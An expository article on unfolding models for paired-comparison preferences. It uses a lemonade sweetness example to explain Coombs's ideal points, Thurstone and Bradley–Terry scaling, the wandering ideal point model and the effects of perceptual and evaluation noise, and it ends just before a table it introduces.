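# Unfolding models for paired comparisons: inferring a person's ideal point when their choices vary

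## Ideal points, midpoints and how unfolding works

Unfolding models are mathematical models of preference for things that a person can have too much or too little of. The American psychologist Clyde Coombs published the idea in 1950 and set it out at length in his 1964 book, *A Theory of Data*. In these models, options and people have positions on the same scale, and a person prefers whichever option is nearer to their own position. Researchers in psychology, sociology, marketing and the study of voting use the models to infer the scale, and the positions of the options and people on it, from people's preferences.

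Most people find lemonade without sugar too sour. Some sugar improves it, but past a certain amount each extra spoonful makes it worse. Liking rises to a peak and then falls, and the best amount of sugar differs from person to person. Money has no such peak, because nearly everyone prefers more of it to less. In *Clyde Hamilton Coombs*, a memoir of his former teacher, Tversky (1992) lists temperature, risk and political conservatism among the attributes that people usually like best at a middling level.

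A person's *ideal point* is the place on the scale that they like best at a given moment. Their preference is *single-peaked* if their liking for the options rises steadily up to the ideal point and falls steadily beyond it. A *paired comparison* is a question about which of two options a person prefers, and *replication* means asking the same person the same question more than once.

To explain the single peak, Coombs and George Avrunin derived it from two assumptions, that good things satiate and that bad things escalate. Each spoonful of sugar adds less pleasure than the one before, while the cloying taste grows faster with every spoonful, so at some amount the next spoonful adds more displeasure than pleasure.

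When people repeat a comparison, they do not always give the same answer. Coombs's original method does not account for this. To see why this matters, we first need to know how the method works when every answer is consistent.

### From an ideal point to a preference order

Take four lemonades, A, B, C and D, with positions 0, 2, 5 and 9 on a scale of sweetness. Write y for a person's ideal point and x for the position of an option. Kamiya, Orlik and colleagues (2004), in *Ranking Patterns of the Unfolding Model and Arrangements*, state the rule of choice as follows: the person prefers option i to option j if and only if

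|y − xᵢ| < |y − xⱼ|

that is, if i is closer to the ideal point than j is. For any two options the boundary is their *midpoint*, the place halfway between them. The midpoint of B and C is (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5. Someone whose ideal point lies to the left of 3.5 prefers B, someone to the right of it prefers C, and someone exactly on it is indifferent.

Coombs explained a person's whole preference order by picturing a folded line. He called the line that carries both options and people the *J scale*, for "joint". If you pick this line up at a person's ideal point, say 4, the two halves hang down together, with C 1 unit below the fold, B 2 units, A 4 units and D 5 units. Reading downwards gives the person's order of preference, C, B, A, D, which Coombs called an *I scale*, for "individual". A researcher normally has only the I scales of many people and has to unfold them to find the J scale they share,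 which is why the method is called *unfolding*.

Four options form six pairs, so there are six midpoints: 1 for A and B, 2.5 for A and C, 3.5 for B and C, 4.5 for A and D, 5.5 for B and D, and 7 for C and D. These midpoints divide the scale into seven regions. People in the same region are on the same side of every midpoint, so they have the same preference order.

| Ideal point | Preference order, best first | Pair that changes places at the upper boundary |
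|---|---|---|
| below 1 | A B C D | A and B |
| 1 to 2.5 | B A C D | A and C |
| 2.5 to 3.5 | B C A D | B and C |
| 3.5 to 4.5 | C B A D | A and D |
| 4.5 to 5.5 | C B D A | B and D |
| 5.5 to 7 | C D B A | C and D |
| above 7 | D C B A | none |

As the ideal point moves from left to right, two neighbours in the order swap at each midpoint, and by the far end the order is completely reversed. According to Kamiya and colleagues, m options whose midpoints all differ allow m(m − 1)/2 + 1 orders. Four options can be arranged in 24 orders, but only 7 are admissible, meaning that some ideal point produces them. The admissible share falls quickly as options are added, to 11 of 120 orders with five options and 46 of 3,628,800 with ten.

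The other 17 orders drop out for two reasons, which are not equally strong. In 16 of them, the person likes some option less than an option on its left and also less than an option on its right, so the preference is not single-peaked. For example, someone who gave the order A, D, B, C would like unsweetened lemonade best, the sweetest one next and the moderate ones least. The seventeenth order, B, C, D, A, is single-peaked, but the distances between the options rule it out. Preferring B to C requires an ideal point below 3.5, while preferring D to A requires one above 4.5.

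So the distance rule requires both a single peak and liking that falls equally fast on either side of it. An option 3 units too sweet must be exactly as good as one 3 units too sour. A person with an ideal point of 3 who hated sourness and did not much mind extra sweetness could well answer B, C, D, A. *Unimodal Social Preference Curves in Unidimensional Unfolding* (Van Blokland-Vogelesang, 1993) separates the two requirements by distinguishing a *qualitative* J scale, on which only the order of the options counts, from a *quantitative* one, on which the order of the midpoints counts too. A qualitative scale with n options allows 2ⁿ⁻¹ preference orders, so four options give eight, which are the seven in the table plus B, C, D, A.

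### From preference orders back to the scale

Suppose a researcher does not know how sweet the lemonades are, or even that sweetness is what the tasters care about. Three tasters give the preference orders A B C D, C B A D and D C B A. The researcher can rebuild the scale from these orders in three steps.

The researcher first looks at which options come last. An option between two others is always closer to the ideal point than at least one of them, so only the two ends of the scale can come last. Here D comes last twice and A once, so A and D are the ends.

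Next comes the taster who likes A best. Since A is an end of the scale, this person's liking can only decline from there on, and the order of preference must be the order along the line. The line therefore runs A, B, C, D. (It could equally run D, C, B, A, since left and right are a matter of convention.)

The remaining order, C B A D, yields something about distances. This taster prefers C to B, so the ideal point lies to the right of the midpoint of B and C. The taster also prefers A to D, so the ideal point lies to the left of the midpoint of A and D. The BC midpoint must then come before the AD midpoint:

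(B + C)/2 < (A + D)/2, and therefore B − A < D − C.

The researcher has correctly found that the *gap* between A and B, meaning the distance between them on the scale, is smaller than the gap between C and D. The gaps are 2 and 4, but the researcher didn't need to measure sweetness or ask anyone how much they prefer one glass to another. If the sweetest lemonade had been at 6 instead of 9, the gap between C and D would have been only 1, the two midpoints would have swapped places, and B C D A would have replaced C B A D in the middle of the table.

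The orders give only limited information about distance. Lemonades at 0, 1, 50 and 52 would produce the same seven orders as lemonades at 0, 2, 5 and 9, because their midpoints come in the same sequence. With four options, the orders reveal only which of the two outer gaps is larger, and nothing about the gap between B and C. Van Blokland-Vogelesang counts twelve possible sequences of midpoints for five options but only two for four, so finding the right sequence for five options settles more comparisons between gaps. Even then, the result is only a partial ranking of distances. Tversky describes it as a separate type of scale, stronger than an ordering of the options but weaker than an interval scale, on which one can compare every distance with every other.

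The method also needs people whose ideal points are in different places, because a single I scale is compatible with several J scales. Hettmansperger and Thomas (1973) call this a major problem for the theory and offer a procedure that estimates how probable each J scale is, given a set of I scales. In the example, the order C B A D on its own fits lines that run A, B, C, D; A, C, B, D; B, C, A, D; or C, B, A, D. These are four of the twelve possible lines, counting mirror images as the same line, and the tasters at the extremes determined which of the four was right.

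Van Schuur, in *Techniques for secondary analysis*, describes a small real case in which two Dutch researchers asked fellow psychologists to rank four statements about what makes people the way they are. The statements were that the right environment can change people in any direction (O), that people change chiefly by understanding their situation (I), that emotions drive behaviour far more than reason does (E), and that inborn characteristics largely determine what someone becomes (A). The colleagues produced six different orders: OIEA, IOEA, IEOA, EIOA, EAIO and AEIO. All six fit one line that runs O, I, E, A, which is naturally read as a dimension from nurture to nature. The order EIOA, which has the same form as C B A D, implies that the gap between O and I is smaller than the gap between E and A. Nobody gave the seventh admissible order, EIAO, but this doesn't count against the scale,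 since a region of the line can have no respondents in it.

Single-peaked preferences also became important in the theory of voting because they can prevent majority cycles, in which one majority prefers 1 to 2, another prefers 2 to 3, and a third prefers 3 to 1. No cycle can occur if an odd number of voters all have ideal points on one J scale. Kamiya and colleagues note that the majority preference is then the order of the voter with the median ideal point. The three tasters above would vote for C over B, B over A and A over D, which is the middle taster's order.

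### What a contradictory answer does

The same logic applies when a person answers paired comparisons rather than giving a complete ranking. A taster with an ideal point of 4 faces six questions, and each answer gives an inequality. Choosing B over A implies y > 1, C over A implies y > 2.5, and C over B implies y > 3.5. Choosing A over D implies y < 4.5, B over D implies y < 5.5, and C over D implies y < 7. Together, the answers place the ideal point between 3.5 and 4.5. Only two of them set these bounds, the ones about the pairs whose midpoints are nearest to 4.

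There are 64 ways to answer six such questions, and 7 of them correspond to an ideal point. Most of the others fail because the answers are circular and so do not form an order. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, state a necessary condition for Coombs's representation that rules out circles: a person who likes a at least as much as b, and b at least as much as c, must like a at least as much as c. They add that the condition is not sufficient. The order B C D A, for example, meets it but does not correspond to any ideal point on the scale.

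If the taster chooses C over B on Monday and B over C on Thursday, the first answer implies y > 3.5 and the second implies y < 3.5. No ideal point satisfies both, and the method has no rule for deciding which inequality to drop. Mistakes can also make the scale itself inconsistent. If one taster's order is C B A D and another's, through a mistake or two, is B C D A, then the gap between A and B has to be both smaller and larger than the gap between C and D.

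Real data usually contain such conflicts. Van Schuur observed that perfect data are mostly found in textbooks, and he blamed the lack of a satisfactory treatment of imperfect data for the technique's relative unpopularity up to the mid-1980s and its absence from most standard statistical packages. One remedy is to look for the scale that fits best. Van Blokland-Vogelesang counts the *inversions* between a person's order and each admissible order, meaning the pairs that are ranked the other way round, and picks the scale with the smallest total over all persons. This produces a scale despite the conflicts, but it can misplace a person. B C D A is one inversion away from B C A D and one away from C B D A, so a taster who gave it would be placed equally well between 2.5 and 3.5 or between 4.5 and 5.5. If this taster's ideal point was really 4 and two answers were wrong, the correct region is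 two inversions away, so the method would not select it.

Counting inversions also treats every departure from the scale as the same kind of thing, which is doubtful because the taster's Monday and Thursday answers could differ for at least three reasons. The taster's ideal point may have moved, for instance from 4 to 3, which is *vacillation*. The ideal point may instead have stayed where it was while the judgment was noisy, because the taster misperceived how sweet a glass was (*perceptual noise*) or compared the attractions of the two glasses inexactly (*evaluation noise*). Or the taster may have preferred C on both days but pointed to the wrong glass on Thursday, which is a *response error*. The record shows one choice of C and one of B in every case, even though both answers are true reports of what the taster wanted at the time under vacillation and one of them is false under response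 error.

The obvious way to learn more is to have each person repeat the comparisons, but survey researchers have seldom had the means to do this. Van Schuur, discussing models that need each respondent's choice probabilities, remarked that asking people to compare all the pairs even once is slow and expensive.

### Models that give each option a score

An older tradition took inconsistency as its starting point. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, a paper of 1927, began from the fact that an observer who compares the same two things on successive occasions gives different answers. His examples were weights, shades of gray and specimens of handwriting. On his account a specimen does not make the same impression every time: the impressions vary around a most common value, with a normal distribution, and on each occasion the observer picks the specimen that makes the stronger impression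 at that moment. Let S₁ and S₂ be the most common values for two specimens, σ₁ and σ₂ the standard deviations of the impressions, and r the correlation between them. Thurstone's law is then

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

where x₁₂ is the observed proportion of choices of specimen 1, converted into standard deviations of the normal curve. His simplest version, Case V, assumes uncorrelated impressions with equal spread and takes that spread as the unit, which leaves S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 x₁₂. The factor is the square root of 2. If an observer picks the first specimen in 76% of comparisons, x₁₂ is about 0.71 and the two scores lie 1 unit apart.

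The *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and Duncan Luce later built on, reaches a similar result with simpler arithmetic. Every option has a positive value v, and in the notation of *Basic Measurement Theory* the probability of choosing a over b is

p(a over b) = vₐ / (vₐ + v_b).

An option with value 3 beats an option with value 1 in three comparisons out of four. If an option's score is the logarithm of its value v, the log-odds of choosing a over b equal the difference between their scores. Odds therefore multiply along a chain, so if a beats b at 3 to 1 and b beats c at 2 to 1, a must beat c at 6 to 1.

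Neither model contains an ideal point. Thurstone required an attribute that each specimen can have "more" or "less" of, and both models place the options on a line where a higher position is always better. They easily accommodate answers that vary, which Coombs's method could not. But they lack the restriction that made unfolding informative, since with suitable scores they can reproduce any of the 24 possible orders of four lemonades, including the 17 that no ideal point can produce. According to Tversky, Coombs did not follow Thurstone because he thought the probabilistic approach rested on strong assumptions that were largely impossible to verify, and he preferred to work from order alone.

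Scores can hide people's preferences when tastes differ. Suppose that half of a large group have ideal points at 0.5 and the other half at 8. The first half rank the lemonades A B C D and the second half D C B A, so each of the six comparisons splits evenly. The Bradley–Terry model, fitted to these choices, assigns all four lemonades the same score, as it would if everyone were indifferent, although every member of the group has a definite and consistent preference. One person whose ideal point was at 0.5 on half of the occasions and at 8 on the other half would produce the same even split.

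## How repeated choices reveal one person's distribution of ideal points

Suppose a person perceives every option's position exactly and never chooses by mistake, so their answers vary only because their ideal point moves. The person's *ideal-point distribution* describes how often their ideal point lies in each part of the scale. The proportion of occasions on which they choose one option over another then measures this distribution at one place on the scale.

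### Choice probabilities as a cumulative distribution

Call the option further to the left in a pair the *lower* option. The taster chooses B over C whenever their ideal point lies below the midpoint, 3.5, so the proportion of days on which they choose B is the proportion of days on which their ideal point lies there. For any pair with xᵢ < xⱼ,

p(i over j) = F((xᵢ + xⱼ)/2)

where F(m), the *cumulative distribution function*, is the proportion of occasions on which the ideal point lies below m.

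Nothing about the pair matters except its midpoint. *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (2026) contains the algebra for a person whose liking falls with the square of the distance from the ideal point y. The advantage of the lower option over the upper one is then proportional to

(xⱼ − xᵢ)(xᵢ + xⱼ − 2y).

The first factor, the gap, is always positive, so the sign of the product depends on the second factor, which is positive when y lies below the midpoint. A wide gap makes the preference stronger, but a choice shows only the direction of the preference.

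Now let the taster's ideal point follow a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 1.5. The midpoint of B and C lies 0.5 below the mean, which is a third of a standard deviation, and a normal variable falls below that level 36.9% of the time. The same calculation for the other pairs gives these probabilities:

| Pair | Positions | Midpoint | Midpoint's distance from the mean, in standard deviations | Probability of choosing the lower option |
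|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0, 2 | 1 | −2 | .023 |
| A and C | 0, 5 | 2.5 | −1 | .159 |
| B and C | 2, 5 | 3.5 | −0.33 | .369 |
| A and D | 0, 9 | 4.5 | 0.33 | .631 |
| B and D | 2, 9 | 5.5 | 1 | .841 |
| C and D | 5, 9 | 7 | 2 | .977 |

The method can now account for the taster who chose C over B on Monday and B over C on Thursday. If the taster's ideal points on the two days are independent, two answers about B and C will differ 47% of the time (2 × .369 × .631), while two answers about A and B will differ only 4% of the time. How consistent the same person appears therefore depends on which pair the researcher repeats.

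The researcher subtracts each probability from the next to find how often the ideal point lies between neighbouring midpoints. From left to right, the seven regions of the scale contain the ideal point on 2.3%, 13.6%, 21.1%, 26.1%, 21.1%, 13.6% and 2.3% of occasions. Each region has its own preference order, so the taster would rank the lemonades C B A D on 26% of occasions, B C A D on 21% and C B D A on another 21%. The subtraction works for a distribution of any shape.

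It also works for the person whose ideal point is 0.5 on half of all occasions and 8 on the other half, and who appeared indifferent under the Bradley–Terry model. All six pairs split evenly, so F is one half at every midpoint, from the lowest, 1, to the highest, 7. The ideal point must therefore be below 1 on half of all occasions and above 7 on the other half.

Pairs with T different midpoints divide a line into T + 1 intervals. Tatli, Chen and Vinayak (2024) prove in *Learning Populations of Preferences via Pairwise Comparison Queries* that the choice proportions uniquely determine the share of ideal points in each interval. They studied populations in which each person answers a single question, but the proof also applies to one person's repeated choices if each occasion is treated as a different person.

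The proof does not apply to options that differ in more than one respect. If the lemonades varied in fizziness as well as sweetness, each pair would divide the plane of possible ideal points along a line. Three pairs could create seven regions, and three choice proportions are too few to determine the share of the person's ideal points in each region. For such a case, Tatli and colleagues construct two distributions that have no region in common but produce the same choice proportions.

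Even on a single line, equal spacing makes some comparisons redundant. With lemonades at 0, 3, 6 and 9, the inner pair and the outer pair have the same midpoint, 4.5, so the six pairs reveal F at only five places.

Greenberg (1965) published an early procedure of this kind soon after Coombs's book, in *A Method of Successive Cumulations for the Scaling of Pair-Comparison Preference Judgments*. He analysed the choices of a population on one scale. The method yields a partial ranking of the distances between options, from which a researcher can construct an interval scale. It also predicts what proportion of the population will like each option best.

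For a single person whose choices vary, the midpoints between neighbouring lemonades give the corresponding predictions. C is the best of the four when the ideal point lies between 3.5 and 7. When offered all four, the taster should therefore choose C on 61% of occasions (.977 − .369), B on 35%, and A and D on 2% each. The researcher can test these predictions by asking a question that was not used in the calculation.

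### Estimating the mean and the spread

Seven regions describe the distribution only coarsely. If a researcher assumes that the distribution is normal, its mean μ and standard deviation σ describe it completely. The researcher first converts each choice proportion into a *normal score*, z, defined so that a normal variable falls below μ + zσ with that proportion. For example, a proportion of .159 has a normal score of −1.

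Thurstone made the same conversion, but here the score has a different meaning. If i is the lower option and m the midpoint, then

z = (m − μ)/σ

so the normal scores, plotted against the midpoints, lie on a straight line. The line has slope 1/σ and crosses zero at the mean ideal point.

In the example, z is −1 at a midpoint of 2.5 and +1 at a midpoint of 5.5. The line rises by 2 over a distance of 3, so its slope is 2/3 and σ is 1.5. It crosses zero at 4, halfway between the two midpoints. On average, this taster would like a lemonade somewhat less sweet than C, but none of the lemonades offered has that sweetness.

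Any two pairs with different midpoints determine the line. The other four pairs provide a check on normality, since a clear bend in the plot would mean that the distribution is not normal. With a limited number of replications, the points scatter around the line even if the distribution is normal, and a proportion of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite normal score.

The researcher can then use the line to predict choices between lemonades the taster has never tried. For glasses at 3 and 7, the midpoint is 5, which is two-thirds of a standard deviation above the mean, so the taster should choose the less sweet glass 75% of the time.

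### When nobody knows where the options lie

All of this assumed that the researcher knew how sweet each glass was. Political parties and holidays usually have no such measurement, so the researcher has to infer their positions from the same choices.

Part of the answer needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. F can only rise from left to right, so if one pair has a higher probability for its lower option than another pair, its midpoint lies further to the right. Van Schuur and Stokman (1979), in *A One-Dimensional Stochastic Unfolding Model with an Application to Party Preferences*, turned this into a procedure for finding the order of Dutch political parties. They arrange the choice proportions of a population in a table and look for an order of the options that makes the numbers change steadily along the rows and columns. For the taster, the probabilities of choosing the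 option in the row over the option in the column are:

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | .023 | .159 | .631 |
| B | | .369 | .841 |
| C | | | .977 |

The numbers rise along each row and down each column, as they should. If the researcher had wrongly put B before A, the first row would have started at .977 (B over A) and then dropped to .369 (B over C). If no order of the options removes such drops, van Schuur and Stokman take that as a first sign that the model does not fit. They credit Greenberg with formulating these restrictions.

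The order A, B, C, D leaves open only whether the BC midpoint comes before the AD midpoint. Since .369 is less than .631, the BC midpoint comes first, so the gap between A and B is smaller than the gap between C and D. Coombs's method needed three tasters with different ideal points to reach the same conclusion. One person who vacillates enough can replace all three, because their ideal point varies over time.

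The normal assumption turns this ranking of gaps into measurements. Let t be an option's distance from the mean ideal point in units of the spread, t = (x − μ)/σ, with negative values to the left of the mean. The midpoint of two options is the average of their positions, so the normal score of a pair is the average of their t values:

z(i, j) = (tᵢ + tⱼ)/2

Three options give three equations with three unknowns. To isolate A, the researcher adds the normal scores of the two pairs that contain A and subtracts the score of the pair that does not:

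t_A = z(A, B) + z(A, C) − z(B, C) = −2 − 1 + 1/3 = −2.67

This is correct, since A lies 4 units below the mean and 4/1.5 is 2.67. The same steps give −1.33 for B and 0.67 for C. Any pair that contains D then gives the value for D. For example, the pair A and D has a score of 0.33, so t for D is 2 × 0.33 + 2.67 = 3.33.

The three gaps are 1.33, 2 and 2.67, which match the true ratio of 2 : 3 : 4. The choices do not determine the scale's unit, its zero point or which end is left, but two measurements fix all three. If the researcher finds that A is at 0 and B at 2, then σ must be 1.5 and μ must be 4, which puts C at 5 and D at 9.

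With three options, any set of three normal scores has a solution. With four, there are six equations for four unknowns, and they can contradict one another. One can divide four options into two pairs in three ways, and each time the normal scores of the two pairs must add up to half the sum of all four t values. So

z(A, B) + z(C, D) = z(A, C) + z(B, D) = z(A, D) + z(B, C).

In the example, the sums are −2 + 2, −1 + 1 and 0.33 − 0.33, so all three are zero. They are zero only because the average position of the four lemonades, 4, equals the mean ideal point. With a mean ideal point of 3, each sum would be 1.33. There are n(n − 3)/2 independent conditions for n options, which gives two for four options and five for five options.

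These conditions can help distinguish an ideal point from a score. In Thurstone's Case V, the normal score of a pair is proportional to the difference between two values. Suppose a person always wants more sugar, and their scores for the four lemonades are 0, 1, 2 and 3, in units that make each normal score equal to the difference. The normal scores for choosing the lower option are −1 for neighbours, −2 for A and C and for B and D, and −3 for A and D. The three sums are then −2, −4 and −4. Under Case V, the last two sums are always equal, but the first equals them only if B and C have the same score.

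A failure does not refute the distance rule, however, because the normal assumption may be wrong instead. Suppose that the taster always chooses the nearer option but their ideal point has an exponential distribution with mean 4, so values near 0 are the most common and higher values become steadily rarer. The sums are then 0.17, 0.58 and 0.66. A researcher who knew the positions would see the bend in the plot of normal scores and could try another distribution. A researcher who did not know them could not make this plot, and could equally conclude from the same three sums that the taster has no ideal point.

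### What the choices leave open

Data can also pass the additivity test when the normal assumption is false. The midpoints in the example are symmetric around 4: 1 and 7, 2.5 and 5.5, and 3.5 and 4.5. Any distribution symmetric around 4 therefore makes all three sums zero.

If the ideal point were equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 8, the choices would pass the test perfectly, but the calculation would give the wrong positions. With A and B fixed at 0 and 2, it would place C at 6.0 and D at 9.9 instead of 5 and 9. The gap between B and C would look slightly larger than the gap between C and D, when it is actually a quarter smaller.

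The result is worse for the person who alternates between 0.5 and 8, because every normal score is zero. Every t is then zero, so all four lemonades are placed at the same point. Without the positions, the normal method fails in the same way as the Bradley–Terry model, and the test does not detect the error.

Precise distances therefore depend on the assumed shape of the distribution. Van Schuur and Stokman note that two earlier unfolding models, by Bechtel (1968) and by Zinnes and Griggs (1974), assume that people's ideal points are normally distributed, and say that their own approach differs from both by avoiding this assumption. Their caution seems right where nothing else is known about the options, since the midpoints keep the same order whatever the shape of F, as long as it keeps rising, although the gaps can then be only partly ranked.

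Known positions remove that difficulty, but the choices still show F only at the midpoints. For example, we can change the taster's normal distribution by moving the 21% of occasions between 2.5 and 3.5 into the range from 2.5 to 2.7, and the 26% between 3.5 and 4.5 into the range from 4.3 to 4.5. F stays the same at 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, but the new distribution has two peaks, near 2.6 and 4.4, with nothing between 2.7 and 4.3.

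Since no ideal point has crossed a midpoint, all six choice probabilities are unchanged. The normal scores still lie exactly on a straight line that crosses zero at 4, and the mean of the new distribution is also about 4. But the taster's ideal lemonade now never has a sweetness of 4, which was the most likely ideal under the normal distribution.

Repeating the same six pairs could never distinguish these two descriptions, but adding a pair of lemonades at 1 and 5 could. Their midpoint is 3, which lies inside the empty stretch. For this pair, the normal distribution predicts that the taster will choose the less sweet glass 25% of the time, while the distribution with two peaks predicts 37%.

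### The wandering ideal point model

One-dimensional models of choices that vary around an ideal point go back at least to work by Coombs and colleagues in 1961. De Soete, Carroll and DeSarbo (1986), in *The wandering ideal point model*, extended the idea to options that differ in several respects at once. Carroll and De Soete (1991), in *Toward a New Paradigm for the Study of Multiattribute Choice Behavior*, explain the mechanism. On each trial the person has a momentary ideal point, which comes from a normal distribution in a space of several dimensions, and chooses the option closer to it. In the standard version the ideal point varies equally and independently in all directions, and its standard deviation serves as the unit of distance. The probability of choosing j over k is then

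p(j over k) = Φ[(u\*ⱼ − u\*ₖ)/d(xⱼ, xₖ)], with u\*ⱼ = μ·xⱼ − ½|xⱼ|².

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, d is the distance between the two options, and μ is the mean ideal point. The dot is the scalar product, which in one dimension is ordinary multiplication.

The formula comes from expanding the squared distance between a momentary ideal point y and an option x, which is |y|² − 2y·x + |x|². The term |y|² is the same for both options, so the nearer option is the one with the larger value of y·x − ½|x|². The average of this value over all occasions is u\*. As y varies, the difference between the two options' values has mean u\*ⱼ − u\*ₖ and a standard deviation equal to the distance between the options. The ratio in the formula is therefore the average advantage of j divided by the standard deviation of that advantage.

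In one dimension, with j as the lower option, the numerator factorises:

u\*ⱼ − u\*ₖ = (xₖ − xⱼ)[(xⱼ + xₖ)/2 − μ]

The first factor and the denominator both equal the gap, so they cancel and leave Φ(m − μ), the cumulative result for a normal distribution with σ as the unit. In the lemonade example one unit is 1.5, so B is at 1.33, C at 3.33 and the mean ideal point at 2.67. The values of u\* are 2.67 for B and 3.33 for C. Dividing their difference, −0.67, by the gap of 2 gives −0.33, and Φ(−0.33) is .369, as in the table of choice probabilities.

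The length of the gap between the options also cancels in several dimensions, where the probability depends on the distance from the mean ideal point to the boundary midway between the options. *The Wandering Ideal Point Model for Analyzing Paired Comparisons Data* (De Soete, Carroll and DeSarbo, 1989) presents the model in its most general form. If the ideal point moves further in some directions than in others, the probability also depends on the direction from one option to the other, but still not on the length of the gap.

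Fitting the model to one person requires many answers from that person. DeSarbo, De Soete and Eliashberg (1987), in *A New Stochastic Multidimensional Unfolding Model*, describe such data as rather difficult to collect. They add that without replications, a researcher can estimate only one mean ideal point for the whole sample.

The illustration in Carroll and De Soete uses the choices of 234 undergraduates, who said for every pair among nine celebrities which one they would rather interview for fifteen minutes. In the fitted model, the politicians, film stars and athletes fell in separate parts of a plane, and the mean ideal point indicated a general preference for the politicians, above all Lyndon Johnson. But the analysis treats the students as replications of one another, so the spread around the mean ideal point may come entirely from differences between students, each of whom could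 have had a perfectly steady preference.

Because the gap cancels, the model also makes a prediction that is hard to believe. Suppose two lemonades are at 3.49 and 3.51, so alike that nobody could taste the difference. Their midpoint is 3.5, the same as for B and C, so the taster should choose the less sweet glass 36.9% of the time, just as with lemonades at 0 and 7. This follows from the assumption that the taster perceives the positions exactly. With an ideal point of 3, the glass at 3.49 is closer by 0.02, so a taster with perfect perception would choose it. Replacing the normal distribution with another shape would still give all these pairs the same prediction, because any distribution has only one value of F at 3.5.

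*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) lists several ways to model the uncertainty in a person's answers, including one that depends only on the boundary between the options, not on how far apart they are. It also describes people as most confident when the options are an intermediate distance apart, because very close options are hard to choose between and very distant ones may lack a common ground for comparison. At least the first reason is familiar from experience. A person given two glasses that taste the same can only guess, and will choose each about half the time wherever their ideal point is.

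## What changes when the options are judged with noise

A taster may judge the glasses with perceptual noise about how sweet each one is, or with evaluation noise when comparing how attractive they are. In either case, the choice probability no longer equals F at the midpoint. Both kinds of noise make a person's answers less consistent, especially when the options are close together. A researcher who ignores the noise will therefore overestimate how much the ideal point moves.

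### Misperceiving where the options lie

Suppose that on each occasion the taster perceives an option at its true position plus a normal random error with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The errors are independent of each other and of the ideal point. Only errors that change between occasions count as noise. If a taster always perceives B as sweeter than it is, B has a different position on that taster's scale.

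The taster can now choose the lower option in two ways. Either they perceive the two options in the right order and their ideal point lies below the perceived midpoint, or they perceive the options in the wrong order and their ideal point lies above the perceived midpoint. Let q be the chance of perceiving the right order and h the chance that the ideal point lies below the perceived midpoint. Then

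p(lower option) = qh + (1 − q)(1 − h).

Multiplying the chances is legitimate only if the perceived order is independent of the perceived midpoint. It is, because the order depends on the difference between the two perceived positions and the midpoint on their sum, and the sum and difference of two independent normal variables with equal variances are independent. The difference has mean g, the true gap, and variance 2s². The perceived midpoint has mean m, the true midpoint, and variance s²/2. So

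q = Φ(g/(s√2)) and h = Φ((m − μ)/√(σ² + s²/2)).

The formula for q is Thurstone's Case V, applied to the question of which glass is sweeter.

Lemonades A and B are at 0 and 2, with s = 1 and the usual ideal-point distribution (mean 4, standard deviation 1.5). The taster perceives their order correctly 92.1% of the time, and the ideal point lies below the perceived midpoint 3.5% of the time. The probability of choosing A is therefore .921 × .035 + .079 × .965, or about .108, compared with .023 without noise. In about seven out of ten of these choices of A, the taster wanted the sweeter lemonade and mistakenly perceived A as sweeter than B.

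The midpoint of C and D, at 5 and 9, is as far above the mean ideal point as the midpoint of A and B is below it. But C and D are twice as far apart, so the taster confuses their order only 0.2% of the time. Noise lowers the probability of choosing C from .977 to .963.

One can also write the formula as

p(lower option) = ½ + 2(q − ½)(h − ½),

which makes its behaviour at the extremes easier to see. As the gap shrinks to nothing, q approaches one half and so does the choice probability, wherever the ideal point is. For the nearly identical glasses at 3.49 and 3.51, the model now gives .499 instead of .369. As the gap grows, q approaches 1 and the choice probability approaches h. Even then the noise does not disappear, because the perceived midpoint still varies. With s = 1, very wide pairs make the standard deviation of the ideal point look like 1.66 instead of 1.5.

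In 1974 Joseph Zinnes and Richard Griggs published an unfolding model in which the positions of options and people are normally distributed. According to DeSarbo and colleagues, the version for several dimensions assumes that a person draws a separate ideal point for each option in the pair. Its equation requires separate draws because it uses the distribution of a ratio between two independent squared distances. The distances would not be independent if the person measured both from the same ideal point.

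The difference is large. On a single line, separate draws lead to the same product rule, but with

q = Φ(g/√(2(σ² + s²))) and h = Φ((m − μ)/√((σ² + s²)/2)).

For A and B with s = 1, the probability of choosing A is .222, twice the value for a single draw. Even if the taster perceives both glasses perfectly, the probability is .174 instead of .023, because the taster judges each glass against a different ideal. This could happen if someone's desire for sweetness fades between the first sip and the second. For two options in view together, a single ideal point per choice seems more natural.

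The Zinnes–Griggs model also gives the ideal point and the options a common variance. This simplifies estimation but fixes in advance how much of a person's inconsistency comes from vacillation and how much from misperception. Zinnes and MacKay (1983), in *Probabilistic Multidimensional Scaling*, instead estimated both a location and an uncertainty for each option. They also described how to use a person's familiarity with each option to choose which comparisons to leave out. Letting the noise vary makes sense because a taster may know one brand of lemonade well and another hardly at all. When the options' variances differ, the perceived gap and the perceived midpoint are correlated, so the simple product rule no longer holds.

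Estimation requires many answers even with the common variance. Stark and Drasgow (2002) simulated the Zinnes–Griggs model in *An EM Approach to Parameter Estimation for the Zinnes and Griggs Paired Comparison IRT Model* and needed at least 400 ratings to estimate the options' parameters reasonably accurately.

### Comparing attractions inexactly

People can also waver between two holidays when they know every detail of both. *Item Response Models for Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (Brown, 2016) describes such cases by giving each option an attraction with a systematic part and a random part. The person chooses the option with the greater attraction at that moment. In ideal-point models, the systematic part decreases with either the distance between the person and the option or half the squared distance.

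With half the squared distance, the lower option's systematic advantage over the upper one is

½(y − xⱼ)² − ½(y − xᵢ)² = g(m − y).

Evaluation noise adds a normal error e, with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, to this advantage. The person chooses the lower option when g(m − y) + e is positive. Dividing by the gap gives the condition

y − e/g < m.

The error therefore has the same effect as an extra movement of the ideal point by e/g. Since the ideal point has variance σ² and e/g has variance τ²/g², the choices follow the cumulative rule with an apparent variance of

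σ² + τ²/g².

If τ = 3, choices between A and B make the taster's ideal point appear to have a standard deviation of 2.12. Choices between A and D, whose gap is 9, give 1.54, close to the true 1.5. The effect of evaluation noise shrinks toward zero as the gap widens, but the s²/2 from perceptual noise remains.

The wandering ideal point model is the case τ = 0. The 1987 model of DeSarbo and colleagues is the case σ = 0, where each consumer has a fixed ideal point and a normal error enters the squared distance to each product.

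For the six pairs of lemonades, the two kinds of noise change the probability of choosing the lower option as follows:

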